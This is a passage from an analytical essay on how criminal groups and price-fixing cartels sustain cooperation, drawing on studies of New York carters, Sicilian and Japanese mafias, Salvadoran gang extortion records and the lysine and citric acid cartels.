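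If $36 million of the $120 million annual total was excess, customers paid about 43 per cent more than the competitive price of $84 million. *Cartage Industry in New York* (Reuter 1993) reports a consistent figure, with prices rising by as much as 50 per cent. The estimate depends on the assumed return. At 8 per cent the excess would be $24 million. But if carters worried that prosecutors might end the scheme, they would have wanted a return above 12 per cent, and the true overcharge would be higher.

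Angell (1996) put the unnecessary charges much higher, at $500 million. He worked for Browning-Ferris Industries, a national waste company trying to win customers from the cartel, so he had an interest in a high number. He also reports that the right to collect rubbish from one skyscraper, the Woolworth Building, sold for $850,000.

The city set maximum prices per cubic yard, but carters got around them by exaggerating the volume of waste they collected. New York Carting billed one hotel for 213 cubic yards a month, while the owner, a former civil engineer, estimated that it produced 48. Customers who noticed the overbilling couldn't switch carters because no other carter would take them.

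Would-be competitors were outsiders too. When the Brooklyn district attorney's office started a carting firm in 1972 as an undercover operation, the firm faced the kind of retaliation that newcomers feared. Reuter thinks the large national companies stayed away mainly because of the industry's reputation. Prosecutions may even have helped the cartel by reminding newcomers and customers of its links to the mafia.

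According to Reuter (1982), in *The value of a bad reputation*, most of the money went to the carters. Racketeers had started the scheme, but by then they had only a secondary role as enforcers. Reuter also warns that not every carter was guilty and that some, especially those trying to run a clean business, may have lost money because of the scheme.

It is harder to say how much of the overcharge would have disappeared without the mafia. The carters were mostly of Italian descent, came from related families and lent each other trucks after breakdowns, all of which made collusion easier. Firms in other industries have fixed prices without racketeers. But 300 firms are a lot for an unenforced agreement, and the carters' willingness to pay forty months' revenue suggests they expected the agreement to last.

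### Bookmakers who could not fix a price

In the same city, bookmakers tried to form a cartel and failed. In *Disorganized Crime*, Reuter used police files, confiscated records and interviews to study bookmaking, moneylending and the illegal lottery known as "numbers". He found many small enterprises, a lot of them short-lived, in all three markets that the mafia supposedly controlled.

Reuter, in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, explains this by three consequences of illegality. Courts will not enforce the firm's contracts, the police may seize its assets, and everyone who works for it risks prison. Junior members can often avoid prison by informing on someone more important. A bookmaker with twenty employees has twenty potential informants, so he has good reason to employ fewer people. The same risk discourages him from expanding into other cities or trades.

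Collusion meets a similar obstacle. The bookmakers who tried to fix prices could not identify and coerce every competitor their customers could turn to. Rivals can see a garbage truck stop at a customer's door, but a bookmaker who hides from the police also hides from the cartel. The mafia operated in both trades, so this comparison suggests that an enforcer's reputation is of little use without monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because waste collection was legal and licensed, while bookmaking was neither.

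The bookmakers did use guarantors. In a passage that Skaperdas quotes, Reuter writes that by the 1960s the American mafia had mostly moved from running illegal businesses to selling them contract insurance. A bookmaker could pay a mafioso regularly for protection against other gangsters and against customers who refused to pay their debts. This made individual deals safer without necessarily raising the price of a bet.

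Leeson and Rogers expect criminals to form hierarchies and collude where a trade is easy to enter, because competition would otherwise destroy their profits. Bookmaking requires little special knowledge, as they note, so bookmakers had a strong motive to collude, but those in New York lacked the means.

Reuter is cautious about generalizing from New York, which is unusually large, has a separate district attorney for each of its five boroughs, and had five active mafia families. He accepts that single groups have controlled illegal markets elsewhere, particularly where one corrupt police force had undisputed authority. He argues that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, but does not specify how small.

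### Japan and the shortage of lawyers

If criminals sell enforcement, they should do more business where the state supplies less of it. Milhaupt and West (2000), in *The Dark Side of Private Ordering*, apply this idea to Japan's organised crime groups, the yakuza, which have worked in fields such as debt collection, bankruptcy and finance. They argue that the yakuza flourished where laws were inefficient and where the state kept the number of lawyers and other legal professionals low.

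Their regressions show that yakuza membership was lower where there were more civil lawsuits, bankruptcies, reported crimes and outstanding loans. One would expect these correlations if people turn to gangsters when they cannot use courts or banks. But each has other possible explanations. People may sue less because gangsters intimidate them, and reported crime may be low because the yakuza keep other criminals away or because victims are afraid to call the police.

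Some yakuza services had obvious victims. Skaperdas reports that property developers hired yakuza specialists to make tenants leave land the developers wanted to build on. Such a contract could satisfy both the developer and the gangster, but the tenant had no say in it.

Milhaupt and West also found that arresting gang members did not slow the groups' growth. They recommend competing with the groups by making it easier to enforce rights lawfully. Later events fit this advice but do not prove it. *The Japanese Mafia* (2006) describes the state taking over protection markets that the yakuza had dominated, and describes the yakuza's long-term prospects as bleak. But a new law against the groups came into force in 1992, just as Japan's economic bubble burst and cut their income, and according to the book, the two effects cannot be completely separated.

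### Taxing drug dealers from inside a prison

The Mexican Mafia is a prison gang with perhaps 150 to 300 full members. It controls little beyond the prisons of southern California, but hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger, pay it 10 to 30 per cent of their revenue. These figures come from *The Mexican Mafia* (2011), a blog summary of work by the political economist David Skarbek.

The gang can tax people outside because most drug dealers expect to go to prison sooner or later. Suppose a dealer takes in $50,000 a year and the gang demands 20 per cent, or $10,000. If he has a one-in-three chance of going to jail that year, paying makes sense as long as he would give more than $30,000 to avoid what the gang would do to him there. A grocer who never expects to be locked up has no reason to pay. Skarbek therefore argues in *Criminal Extortion* that this kind of extortion depends on the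 gang's power in prison, who the victim is, and what illegal business he is in.

Since the gang takes a share of the dealers' revenue, it gains when they earn more. It therefore has a reason to enforce their deals, settle their disputes and protect them from robbery, even though it also threatens them. Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive punishment*, notes that Skarbek borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". Unlike a bandit passing through a village, who takes everything, a stationary bandit plans to stay, so he takes a regular share and leaves people enough to keep working.

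Prisons are a rare place to see when people start to need such an organisation. In Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek explains that there were no prison gangs of this kind before about the 1950s. In *Covenants without the Sword*, Skarbek (2016) compares prisons around the world where officials provide too little order, and attributes differences in how inmates keep order to the size and make-up of the inmate population. In some prisons inmates shun people who break their word, while others have more centralised arrangements, such as gangs. Shunning requires prisoners to know who has cheated whom, which becomes difficult among thousands of strangers. However, American prisons changed in many other ways as they grew, so the timing alone doesn't prove that size was the cause.

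Prison gangs can both help and harm outsiders. Lessing, in *A Hole at the Center of the State*, finds that they organise and pacify street crime in Brazil and Central America as well as California, and then tax the proceeds. Residents may get quieter streets as a result, but only while peace suits the gang. Gangs can also use their control to start violence, and some have organised mass violence to force concessions from governments.

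### Is it only extortion?

All of this assumes that the guarantor provides a useful service. Another common view is that racketeers impose themselves on harmless traders who don't want them. If so, studying mafias would teach us about threats but very little about trust infrastructure.

The evidence is against this as a general description. The coachman missed his protector. *Is Sicily the future of Russia* (1994) cites reports from the early 1990s that the managers of a Moscow nightclub had asked for protection and agreed to pay $1,200 a month, and that gangsters had recovered, within three days, a million roubles stolen from a St Petersburg businessman. The New York carters relied on the committee's rulings when they paid large sums for customers.

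However, a client's gratitude is weak evidence if the guarantor created the danger. Franchetti thought that once criminals dominate most social relationships, avoiding harm can no longer be separated from gaining a benefit, because paying them not to attack may also buy their help. For example, a shopkeeper who pays criminals not to break his windows may also benefit when they force a rival to close.

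If the guarantor and his threats both disappeared, a shopkeeper whose only danger was the guarantor would be better off. The carters would lose their cartel profits, and some of the coachman's purchases would become riskier. A dealer in Los Angeles could end up better or worse off, depending on whether his share of the order the gang provides is worth more than the tax.

Whether carters joined the cartel willingly or out of fear matters less to outsiders than to the members. A hotel in New York paid the same inflated bill in either case.

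### Brotherhoods with many aims

The criminologist Letizia Paoli objects that mafias are brotherhoods with many aims, so a theory that treats them as firms selling one product leaves out most of what holds them together.

Mafias and prison gangs can be more than protection businesses. When Antonio Calderone joined the Sicilian mafia, he learned at his initiation that a member enters with blood and can leave only with blood, a commitment that security companies don't require. *Crime, Networks and Power* (Scalia, 2016) describes mafiosi who supported the uprisings against the Bourbon monarchy, held public office and manipulated the local culture of honour and friendship. The Primeiro Comando da Capital in São Paulo began as a group of prisoners protecting themselves. Reuter and Paoli (2020) report that it now partly controls drug markets and runs an alternative justice system in parts of Brazil.

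Gambetta acknowledges the ties of honour and kinship. His essay lists four reasons why people cooperate (fear, interest, values and personal bonds) and observes that the mafia uses all of them at once. For lack of space he examines only fear and interest in detail, but he also argues that these two can make people go along with the mafia even if they have no kin in it and don't care about its code. His claim that mafiosi "as such" sell only protection is easier to criticize, because if everything else a mafioso does counts as a sideline, hardly any fact about mafiosi could disprove it.

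The two accounts imply different outcomes when lawful enforcement improves. A firm that sells only protection should shrink as its customers leave, while a brotherhood could keep its members and find them other work. Japan offers some support for both. The yakuza declined as the state took over their markets, but they had also moved into property speculation and a form of blackmail in which they bought a company's shares and threatened to disrupt its shareholders' meeting.

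The brotherhood may support trust mainly by giving members a way to bind one another to the group. An irreversible initiation works as a commitment device. A group whose members can rely on one another has more to sell to clients, and it can take up new kinds of crime without rebuilding trust.

### What defectors and court files can show

Gambetta's book draws heavily on the confessions of eight mafiosi and the trials that followed. Without defectors, outsiders would know very little about initiations, internal disputes or how a guarantor chooses his clients. Details that several defectors give independently, or that documents confirm, are quite reliable.

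Mafia defectors have their own reasons for talking. Tommaso Buscetta confessed in the 1980s after half his family was murdered, and his evidence helped bring nearly 500 people to trial. A defector like him may want revenge on one faction, and later defectors have also had laws that reward cooperation. He may also prefer to remember himself as a respected judge of disputes rather than an extortionist, which would make the mafia seem closer to Gambetta's theory than it was.

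Written rules have a similar weakness. Skarbek uses the Mexican Mafia's constitution as a source, which can show what the gang expected of its members but not whether they obeyed. According to Gambetta, Sicilian mafiosi often broke or manipulated their norms.

Police files can make a group look more powerful than it is. Jonathan Rubinstein and Simon Wynn studied the vending-machine business for the National Institute of Justice's *Racketeering in Legitimate Industries* (1983). Reputed racketeers had worked in the industry for years, often openly. But the researchers found little sign that these men ran their firms differently from anyone else, and no evidence of a continuing conspiracy among the legitimate owners. Investigators had often treated a connection to a known mafioso as proof of control. Their accusations still discouraged honest competitors from entering the industry.

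Reuter's figures for New York are more convincing because they come from sale prices that carters reported to a regulator when they transferred customers, not from anyone's description of the mafia. The carters had also bet their own money that the agreement would hold. The records still cover only the people who took part.

The people who suffered most from a mafia may not appear in any case file. Gambetta points out that Sicilians who wanted nothing to do with the mafia often emigrated or kept quiet, which reduced opposition to it. A trial can establish who paid whom for protection, but the businesses these Sicilians never started show up only in statistics for whole towns and regions.

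## Statistical studies of mafias and gangs

The usefulness of statistics for whole towns and regions depends on the comparison used. A region with a mafia usually differs from its neighbours in other ways too, and some of those differences may be why it has a mafia.

### Where the Sicilian mafia arose

In Bandiera's model, the mafia earns more where more landowners bid against each other for protection. To test this, she used an 1881 parliamentary survey in which mayors described the size of local landholdings and prosecutors described how active the mafia was. She turned their answers into numbers for 70 towns in western Sicily.

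Small or medium holdings prevailed in 55 of the towns and large estates in the other 15. The mafia was clearly active in 28 of the 55 (51 per cent), but in only 3 of the 15 (20 per cent). On a scale of mafia activity from 0 to 3, towns with small or medium holdings scored about 0.7 higher. The gap hardly changed when Bandiera compared towns within the same province. When she also controlled for vineyards, which were worth more than grain fields and so needed more protection, the gap fell to about 0.6 and the margin of error just included zero.

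The comparison group has only fifteen towns. If prosecutors in three more of them had reported an active mafia, the group's figure would have risen from 20 to 40 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the other towns.

The weakest assumption is that nothing else about the towns with divided land attracted the mafia. Bandiera had no figures on bandits, absentee landlords or the quality of local policing. She points out that large landowners may have been better at lobbying for police, which would produce the same pattern even if landowners never competed for protection. The end of feudalism had also increased both the number of people selling protection and the number buying it, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

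Another explanation is the lemon trade. The British navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, and Sicily became a leading supplier. Exports of lemon juice from the port of Messina rose from 740 barrels in 1837 to more than 20,000 in 1850. Groves needed expensive irrigation and took years to mature, and a thief could strip the ripe fruit in one night. Growers hired mafiosi as guards and relied on them to enforce contracts with the brokers who sold to exporters. When a grower and a broker agreed on a sale, they put a fruit on top of the gate to show that the mafia was protecting the grove.

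The same parliamentary inquiry asked local judges across the island which form of crime was most common. Judges in 51 of 143 towns named the mafia. They were about 20 percentage points more likely to do so in towns where citrus was a main crop, after allowing for other crops, land reform and the size of plantations.

The mafia may have come first, with growers planting lemons where they could get protection. Frost helps to rule this out because it kills lemon blossom and the mafia could not affect it. Using only the differences in citrus growing that frost predicts raises the estimate from 20 to about 54 points. This assumes that a mild climate brought in the mafia only through lemons. But the mildest land was near the coast, where there were also ports and trade, and the higher estimate may partly reflect their effects.

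Land division predicts the mafia less well in this larger group of towns. Land reform is still associated with the mafia, but a direct measure of how finely the land was divided is not, and judges in towns with large plantations were over 20 percentage points more likely to name the mafia. That is hard to reconcile with Bandiera's result. The grading may explain part of the discrepancy. Fewer than one judge in ten wrote anything about how strong the mafia was, and it is unclear what Bandiera's finer grades are based on in the other towns.

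Both sets of figures fit the view that people buy private protection where they have something worth stealing and the police are weak, but they do not measure the harm the mafia then did to everyone else.

### What a mafia cost two regions

*The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (Pinotti, 2015) estimates these costs for Apulia and Basilicata, two regions in south-east Italy. Both had little organised crime until the 1970s, when mafia groups expanded there from other parts of the south.

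No single Italian region is a good match for either of them, so Pinotti built a match by averaging other regions. In this method, called *synthetic control*, a researcher looks for a mix of unaffected regions that resembled the affected one for years before the change, and tracks that mix afterwards. Suppose that before the change, income per head was 100 in the affected region, 90 in region A and 115 in region B. A mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B also comes to 100. If incomes in A and B later double, the mix reaches 200, and if the affected region has reached only 168, its estimated loss is 16 per cent.

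Pinotti's actual estimate is also 16 per cent of GDP per head. The two regions had been growing about as fast as the southern regions with little mafia activity, but Pinotti found that they fell behind within a few years around the mid-1970s. In the 2012 version of the paper, Pinotti also found that murders rose sharply compared with the synthetic region.

Pinotti used electricity consumption to check whether GDP was lower only because businesses had stopped reporting their income. Unreported workshops still use electricity, and he concluded that economic activity had really been lost. He attributes the loss to the replacement of private capital with less productive public investment.

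In *Estimating the economic costs of organized crime by synthetic control methods*, Becker and Klößner repeated the calculation with the same data but different software and concluded that the original figure was slightly too high. Klößner's 2016 draft of the replication also reports that more general versions of the method give very similar results. So the estimate doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation.

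The method assumes that nothing else held back Apulia and Basilicata from the mid-1970s on. If a large local industry had collapsed in those years, the estimate of the mafia's effect would have included that damage. The regions are also neighbours that changed course at about the same time, so they provide little more evidence than a single case would.

Even if the mafia caused the whole 16 per cent loss, the estimate covers everything the mafia did there and cannot isolate the harm added by its members' cooperation. Some of the same men might have robbed and extorted on their own if they had been unable to trust each other.

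### The pact in El Salvador

El Salvador had the same criminals before and after 2016, but the relations between them changed. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, had been fighting over territory where they could extort businesses. In 2015 the country had the highest murder rate in the world, at 103 per 100,000 people. On 26 March 2016 the gangs' leaders unexpectedly announced a non-aggression pact, under which each gang would stay out of the other's territory and stop attacking its members.

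The gangs set up a committee of 12 to handle boundary disputes. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one gang representative said. The committee was trust infrastructure because it let the leaders treat a stray shooting as a breach to settle instead of a reason to go back to war.

Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, studied how the pact affected the gangs' victims. They used the records of a large wholesale distributor that delivers consumer goods and medicines to shops and pharmacies in almost every part of the country. When one of its drivers stops to pay a gang, he has to call the company's security team, which confirms the amount with the gang's representative and writes it down to prevent drivers from inventing payments. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from 50 cents to $140.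 On trips with any extortion, payments totaled about $16 on average, or half a driver's daily wage.

These records are much better than most evidence on extortion, which comes from surveys that ask people whether they have paid. The security team had no obvious reason to report more or less depending on which gangs were present.

The pact could matter only where the gangs had been rivals, so Brown and colleagues compared contested municipalities with those dominated by one gang. They classified each municipality by who had committed its gang murders over the previous three years. In about a quarter of municipalities, one gang was responsible for nearly all of them, and these formed the comparison group. In the rest, both gangs had committed murders, so the researchers counted them as contested. If payments rose by 30 per cent in contested areas and by 5 per cent in the others, for example,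 the researchers would attribute the difference to the pact.

The pact gradually raised payments by 20 to 25 per cent, and the increase became statistically significant after about four months. The gangs did not stop trucks noticeably more often, but they asked for more each time. Buchanan's argument that a monopolist sells less of a harmful product is therefore not reassuring here.

The result survives a long list of checks:

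- Some routes pass through both kinds of municipality. On those routes, payments in the contested part rose by about 23 per cent relative to the rest.
- When the researchers used the gang membership of prisoners instead of murders to decide which areas were contested, the increase was 24 to 29 per cent.
- With much smaller areas, it was 17 to 22 per cent.
- A police programme against gangs, which began in some municipalities in 2015, made almost no difference to the estimate.

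The standard error of the main estimate is consistent with an increase of between about 4 and 50 per cent, so the direction is better established than the size.

The main assumption is that without the pact, payments would have followed the same trend in both groups. They did so before the pact, as far as the data show, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to. If the gangs also raised their demands in the comparison areas because of the pact, the true effect is larger than the estimate. All the payments come from a single company that had a security team and was often the only supplier of its products, so a street vendor selling tortillas may have had a very different experience.

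A study that only compared areas before the pact would have concluded the opposite, that rivalry is bad for victims. Extortion payments were then higher in contested areas than in those with one dominant gang, because gangs fight hardest over the places where there is most money to collect. The researchers had to follow the same places over time to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the wealth that had attracted it. The same problem affects any study that compares towns at a single date, including those on Sicily.

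### Why killings fell and payments rose

The rise in payments was not obvious in advance, because peace should have lowered them if the gangs had been extorting businesses mainly to pay for the war.

While the two gangs were rivals, victims also could not choose the one that charged less. A driver had to pay whichever gang controlled the street where he was delivering. Skaperdas's account of armed competition implies that ending the rivalry would not by itself have made extortion more expensive.

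Brown and colleagues argue that fighting interfered with collecting extortion payments. A gang has a limited number of members, and those guarding a border cannot also watch delivery trucks and threaten drivers. War also makes collecting more dangerous.

A variant of the earlier price-fixing example shows how this works. Suppose shops in a gang's territory buy 20 − P units from a distributor at a price of P, and the gang charges the distributor a fee of e on each unit. The distributor is the only supplier, has no other costs, and earns most by charging (20 + e) / 2, at which it sells (20 − e) / 2 units. In peacetime, the gang collects

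e × (20 − e) / 2,

which is highest at a fee of 10. The distributor then charges 15 and sells 5 units, and the gang collects 50.

Now suppose the gang is at war, and each extra unit of fee costs it 2 to enforce because its members are needed elsewhere. It keeps

e × (20 − e) / 2 − 2e,

which is highest at a fee of 8. The distributor charges 14 and sells 6 units, and the gang keeps 32, before paying for the war itself. When peace comes, the fee rises by 25 per cent, from 8 to 10, and the shops pay 15 instead of 14. (These numbers are invented to resemble the real result.)

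An agreement between rival gangs makes each gang's promise to stay away believable enough for the other to move its men from the border to the delivery routes. Killings fall at the same time because there is no longer any territory to win.

The explanation assumes that fighting makes it harder to collect payments. If fighting and collecting did not interfere with each other, the gang in the example would charge 10 in both war and peace. Brown and colleagues found some support for this assumption. After the pact, police arrested more gang members for making threats, while arrests of other people for threats did not increase. They also found weaker evidence that the time between drivers' payments and deliveries grew, and that demands rose most at shops that received valuable deliveries.

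Household income, household spending and the brightness of lights at night (a common proxy for economic activity) did not change significantly. This is evidence against the competing explanation that peace made people richer and gave the gangs more to take.

### Who bore the cost

The distributor passed the cost of extortion on to shops. Its margin, the difference between what it pays for goods and what it charges shops, rose by almost 12 per cent on the deliveries closest to where drivers had paid a gang. Brown and colleagues calculate that an extra dollar of extortion added nearly a dollar to the nearest shop's bill. Within 5 kilometres, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

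The margin rose most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices rise, and hardly changed on toiletries. Poor households spend more of their income on staples, so they probably paid a disproportionate share.

None of these customers had any part in the pact. The distributor did not agree to it either, but had a way to recover its money.

In the contested areas, retail prices for medicines in pharmacies also rose by about 8 per cent, and by about 5 per cent for drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and asthma. Public hospital admissions for illnesses that get worse when patients skip their medication rose by about 9 per cent, or roughly one additional admission a month per municipality, compared with an average of 15. Admissions for all causes did not change significantly.

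The rise in medicine prices is harder to attribute to the gangs than the rise in the distributor's own bills. On an average trip, shops paid the distributor $3,467 for goods that had cost it $2,921, a margin of $546. Even if that margin had risen by 12 per cent on every delivery, wholesale prices would have risen by only about 2 per cent. The distributor's margin on medicines may be higher than its average, and pharmacies add their own markup, but an 8 per cent increase seems to need some further explanation.

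The gangs may also have started to demand more from pharmacies directly, although El Salvador's health ministry says this is much less common than extortion of suppliers. Prices of drugs from other distributors rose by the same amount, which suggests that those companies were paying more too, but something unrelated to deliveries could also have raised prices in those areas. There is little price data from before the pact, because the government collected pharmacy prices only three times before January 2016 and monthly after that. The increase in extortion payments is therefore much better established than the increase in hospital admissions.

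### How many lives a truce saves, and whose

Despite these harms, the national murder rate dropped by nearly half in the three months after the pact and stayed at about that level through 2019. Gang murders fell in the contested municipalities but barely changed where one gang was already dominant, so a nationwide trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

An earlier truce had a similar effect. After the government negotiated it in March 2012, murders fell by more than half within a month. The government called off the truce in June 2013, and violence rose later, after a newly elected government returned to confronting the gangs. This suggests that the number of killings depends on relations between the gangs, though government policy was also changing. Lessing's account of prison gangs that pacified the streets in Brazil suggests the same.

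But many of the people saved were probably gang members. Brown and colleagues conclude that the pact mainly reduced violence between the gangs. It had no significant effect on robbery, petty theft or domestic violence, so it did not make ordinary people noticeably safer from those crimes. Gang members' lives count too, but they took part in the conflict, or at least belonged to a gang that did. Outsiders benefited because fewer bystanders were shot and people had the relief of living on quieter streets, but the study does not measure either benefit.

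Brown and colleagues roughly compared the pact's costs and benefits, using standard estimates of the monetary value of a life. They conclude that the higher extortion cancels out a sizeable part of the benefit from fewer murders, and possibly all of it. The result depends heavily on the value chosen for a life and on how far one distributor's experience applies to the whole economy. Counting only outsiders would make the pact look worse, because it would exclude the gains to gang members but not the customers' losses.

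Many Salvadorans seem to have judged the earlier truce this way. In a survey, 47 per cent said it mainly benefited the gangs, and only 16 per cent said it benefited the general population.

The records cannot show whether the pact would have held without its committee. Fear of revenge alone might have kept the peace between the gangs. The study is therefore strong evidence that cooperation between criminals can harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence about what made that cooperation possible.

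The same harm could arise without any agreement. Brown and colleagues warn that police who concentrate on one gang may leave its rival with a monopoly, and businesses on the rival's territory may then pay more.

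## Records of price-fixing cartels

Companies that fix prices don't use violence to punish cheats, yet many have maintained their agreements for years. They also leave better records than gangs do. Regulators have seized their spreadsheets and minutes, and members have confessed in return for lower fines. The U.S. Department of Justice (2000) describes how the FBI secretly taped one cartel's meetings with the help of a cooperating witness.

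*How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) draws on about 20 cartel cases that the European Commission decided around 2000 to 2004. Three of the best documented involve lysine (an animal feed additive), citric acid (a food additive) and vitamins. Some companies belonged to more than one of these cartels. The Swiss firm Hoffmann-La Roche helped form the citric acid cartel in 1991 because its vitamin cartels had been so profitable. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American food processor, belonged to the citric acid cartel and was soon fixing the price of lysine as well.

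### Why the lysine producers needed quotas

The lysine producers first agreed only on a price, because they could not settle how to divide the market. From November 1992 the price rose to 98 cents a pound, but by March 1993 the agreement had broken down and the price had fallen to 68 cents. In late 1993 they agreed on a sales quota for each firm, and after that, according to Harrington, their collusion was highly effective.

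This comparison is useful because the same firms sold the same product in both periods. But the quotas also ended a quarrel, so the price may have held because each firm had accepted its share rather than because cheating had become easier to see.

Quotas make cheating easier to see. Each customer negotiates its price in private, so a discount is hard to detect, but a firm that gives many discounts will sell more than its share. Terence Wilson, an ADM executive, was recorded telling the other cartel members that if ADM could be sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, it would charge the agreed price and he did not care what they charged.

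Most cartels based the quotas on past sales. The citric acid producers used their average sales from 1988 to 1990, which gave 32 per cent to the largest firm, Haarmann & Reimer, and 26.3 per cent to ADM. In the lysine cartel, ADM was a newcomer with a large modern factory, so its past sales understated its capacity. It invited its rivals to inspect the factory to convince them of that capacity and its low costs. A visitor from Ajinomoto, the largest producer, tried to get a sample of the microbe ADM used. ADM asked for a third of the world market and settled for about 26 per cent, with a promise of extra growth later.

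### Sales reports and false figures

By the seventh of each month, every citric acid producer reported its sales to the office of the president of the producers' trade association. The office then telephoned the figures back, broken down by firm and region. Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto compiled a monthly scorecard for lysine, which the five firms discussed at quarterly meetings. Managers in the cartel for vitamins A and E spoke by telephone every week. If a firm was ahead of its quota, the others expected it to slow its sales before the end of the year.

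Monthly reports help a cartel detect cheating sooner, but only if they are accurate, and a firm that has sold more than its quota has a reason to lie.

ADM told its lysine partners that Swiss accountants audited its citric acid sales every year. Audits did not stop all the lying. A memo from January 1994 revealed that Ajinomoto had kept 3,500 tons of lysine out of the auditors' sight. Cheil, a small Korean producer, told the Commission that it had always understated its sales. (A firm facing a fine may want to look like a disloyal member, so its word on this is not worth much.)

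The lysine producers still acted as if they trusted the sales figures they reported to each other. At a meeting in Atlanta in January 1995, they were pleased that sales had differed very little from the quotas, though they were judging this by those figures.

Cheating on quality is harder to count. Makers of graphite electrodes, which steelworks use, agreed to price 28-inch electrodes 10 per cent above the standard price and 30-inch electrodes 40 per cent above it. One member, Showa Denko, then introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. The market leaders told it to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the product, and it stopped selling it. Other cartels standardised their products or agreed on delivery charges to prevent such disguised discounts.

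### Compensation instead of punishment

By the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer had sold far more citric acid than its quota allowed, and ADM had sold far less. The cartel's rules required the firm that oversold to buy the difference from the firm that undersold, in this case 7,000 tons. Haarmann & Reimer was reluctant. A Roche executive who chaired the cartel warned that refusing would "undermine the trust necessary to maintain the cartel", and Haarmann & Reimer paid.

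The two firms that fix a price of 10 and sell 5 units each illustrate this rule. Suppose one year the first firm sells 6 units and the second sells 4, so they earn 60 and 40. The next year, the first firm buys one unit from the second at the full price of 10 and resells it as part of its own 5. It earns 40 and the second firm earns 60. Over the two years, each has earned 100, the same as if both had kept to their quotas. The price has stayed at 10, so customers gain nothing from the dispute. In a price war, both firms would have lost money and customers would have paid less.

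The rule also works when nobody has cheated. If a firm oversells because a customer ordered more, its partners can correct the numbers without accusing anyone or deciding whether the firm meant to oversell.

However, the rule only takes back the gain, so a firm that expects to escape detection some of the time still has a reason to oversell. The rule also needs something to make the firm pay, and Harrington suggests that this was the threat of a price war. His theoretical work with Andrzej Skrzypacz concludes that if firms can see each other's sales but not prices, the threat of a price war cannot sustain collusion by itself, but compensation backed by that threat can.

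When Sewon, a Korean lysine producer, demanded a cartel quota of 50,000 tons instead of 37,000, ADM threatened to push the American price down to $1.30 a kilogram, below Sewon's target of $2.20, and to sell five times as much lysine in Korea. Ajinomoto's European subsidiary threatened to file an anti-dumping complaint against Sewon, which would have used a law on unfair trade to discipline a member of an illegal cartel. Sewon gave in to that threat.

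### Help from outside the cartel

Cartel members could also get reliable figures from outsiders. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes a Zurich company called Fides, which collected orders, production and sales figures from cartonboard makers and sent back totals that supposedly did not identify individual firms. Fides did the same for several other international cartels. Lawful industries also use such services, so a regulator who sees only the service cannot easily tell whether its clients are a cartel.

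Governments can accidentally help cartel members monitor each other. In the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, four Japanese producers shared the European market with the German firm Hoechst. Japan's published export statistics showed more sorbates leaving the country than the Japanese members had admitted to selling. The members called the difference "grey material". Hoechst could use the statistics to check on the Japanese producers, who had no comparable figures for Hoechst.

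The evidence does not support blaming the high price of sorbates on those statistics. The cartel had been setting quotas since at least 1978, and the grey material shows that some members underreported even though an official figure could expose them. Roche, however, used the same kind of data for vitamin B2. Takeda was the only cartel member producing it in Japan, so the national total was close to Takeda's own figure.

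### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners raised prices without agreeing on a price or a quota. Their trade association, the Sugar Institute, issued a Code of Ethics and enforced rules of trade. Genesove and Mullin, in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, explain that these rules were meant to make price cuts easier for other refiners to detect. A favour to one customer is easier to notice if every refiner sells on the same terms.

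The refiners met weekly, and detailed notes of the meetings survive. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used these notes to study the discussions in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*. The refiners used the meetings to interpret their rules and adapt them to new cases. A refiner who planned something unusual could explain it in advance so that the others would not mistake it for cheating. When a refiner was suspected of cheating, the group tried to establish what had happened. Refiners did cheat, but the others responded with discussion more often than with a price war.

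In simple models of collusion, including the earlier two-firm example, partners stop cooperating when they notice cheating. The refiners talked first, much as the New York carters did through their grievance committee, except that no mafioso enforced the rulings. Talking first makes sense when evidence is ambiguous, because a price war over a misunderstanding costs everyone money. But the notes come from one industry with an unusually elaborate association, and its members may have shown restraint only because they knew a price war was possible.

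The government eventually took the Institute to court, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1936.

### What buyers and rivals lost

Connor (1998) estimates in *Archer Daniels Midland* that the lysine and citric acid cartels overcharged American buyers by at least $250 million in 1994 and 1995. Those buyers mostly used the products to make feed and food, so farmers and shoppers probably paid part of the overcharge.

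Any such figure depends on what the price would have been without the cartel. When ADM entered the lysine market, the Asian producers were already colluding, and the average American price was $1.32 a pound. It fell to 68 cents while ADM was undercutting them to win customers. The first price is too high to use as the competitive price, and the second may be too low, because ADM seems to have been building up its sales to demand a larger quota. The 98 cents of the first short-lived agreement was 44 per cent above 68 cents, but would be only 22 per cent above a competitive price of 80 cents.

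Some cartels also attacked competitors that had not joined. Makers of district heating pipes hired away key employees of Powerpipe, a Swedish firm outside their cartel, and organised a boycott of its customers and suppliers after Powerpipe won a large German contract. Makers of carbon products agreed to refuse graphite to an East German firm and undercut it with every customer. A cartel member eventually took the firm over. Roche instead limited competition from Coors, an American producer outside its cartel, by contracting to buy half of Coors's vitamin B2 capacity. Roche's partner BASF bought some of this from Roche so that the two shared the cost in proportion to their quotas.

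The boycott and the graphite ban required trust within the cartel. If one member had kept supplying the East German firm, that member would have won a customer and the ban would have failed.

### How long cartels last

The U.S. Department of Justice says that the lysine cartel's methods, such as score sheets and compensation schemes, also appeared in other cartels. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities caught after 1990. About 80 per cent exchanged information on sales, production or prices, and a third had a compensation scheme. Only 19 per cent were known to have carried out a punishment, although nearly all could threaten one. Members of every cartel met face to face.

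On average the cartels lasted 8.1 years, and half lasted at least 7. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, an earlier survey of many studies, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) put the average at about five years but noted that many cartels collapse within a year, while many others last five to ten years and some last for decades.

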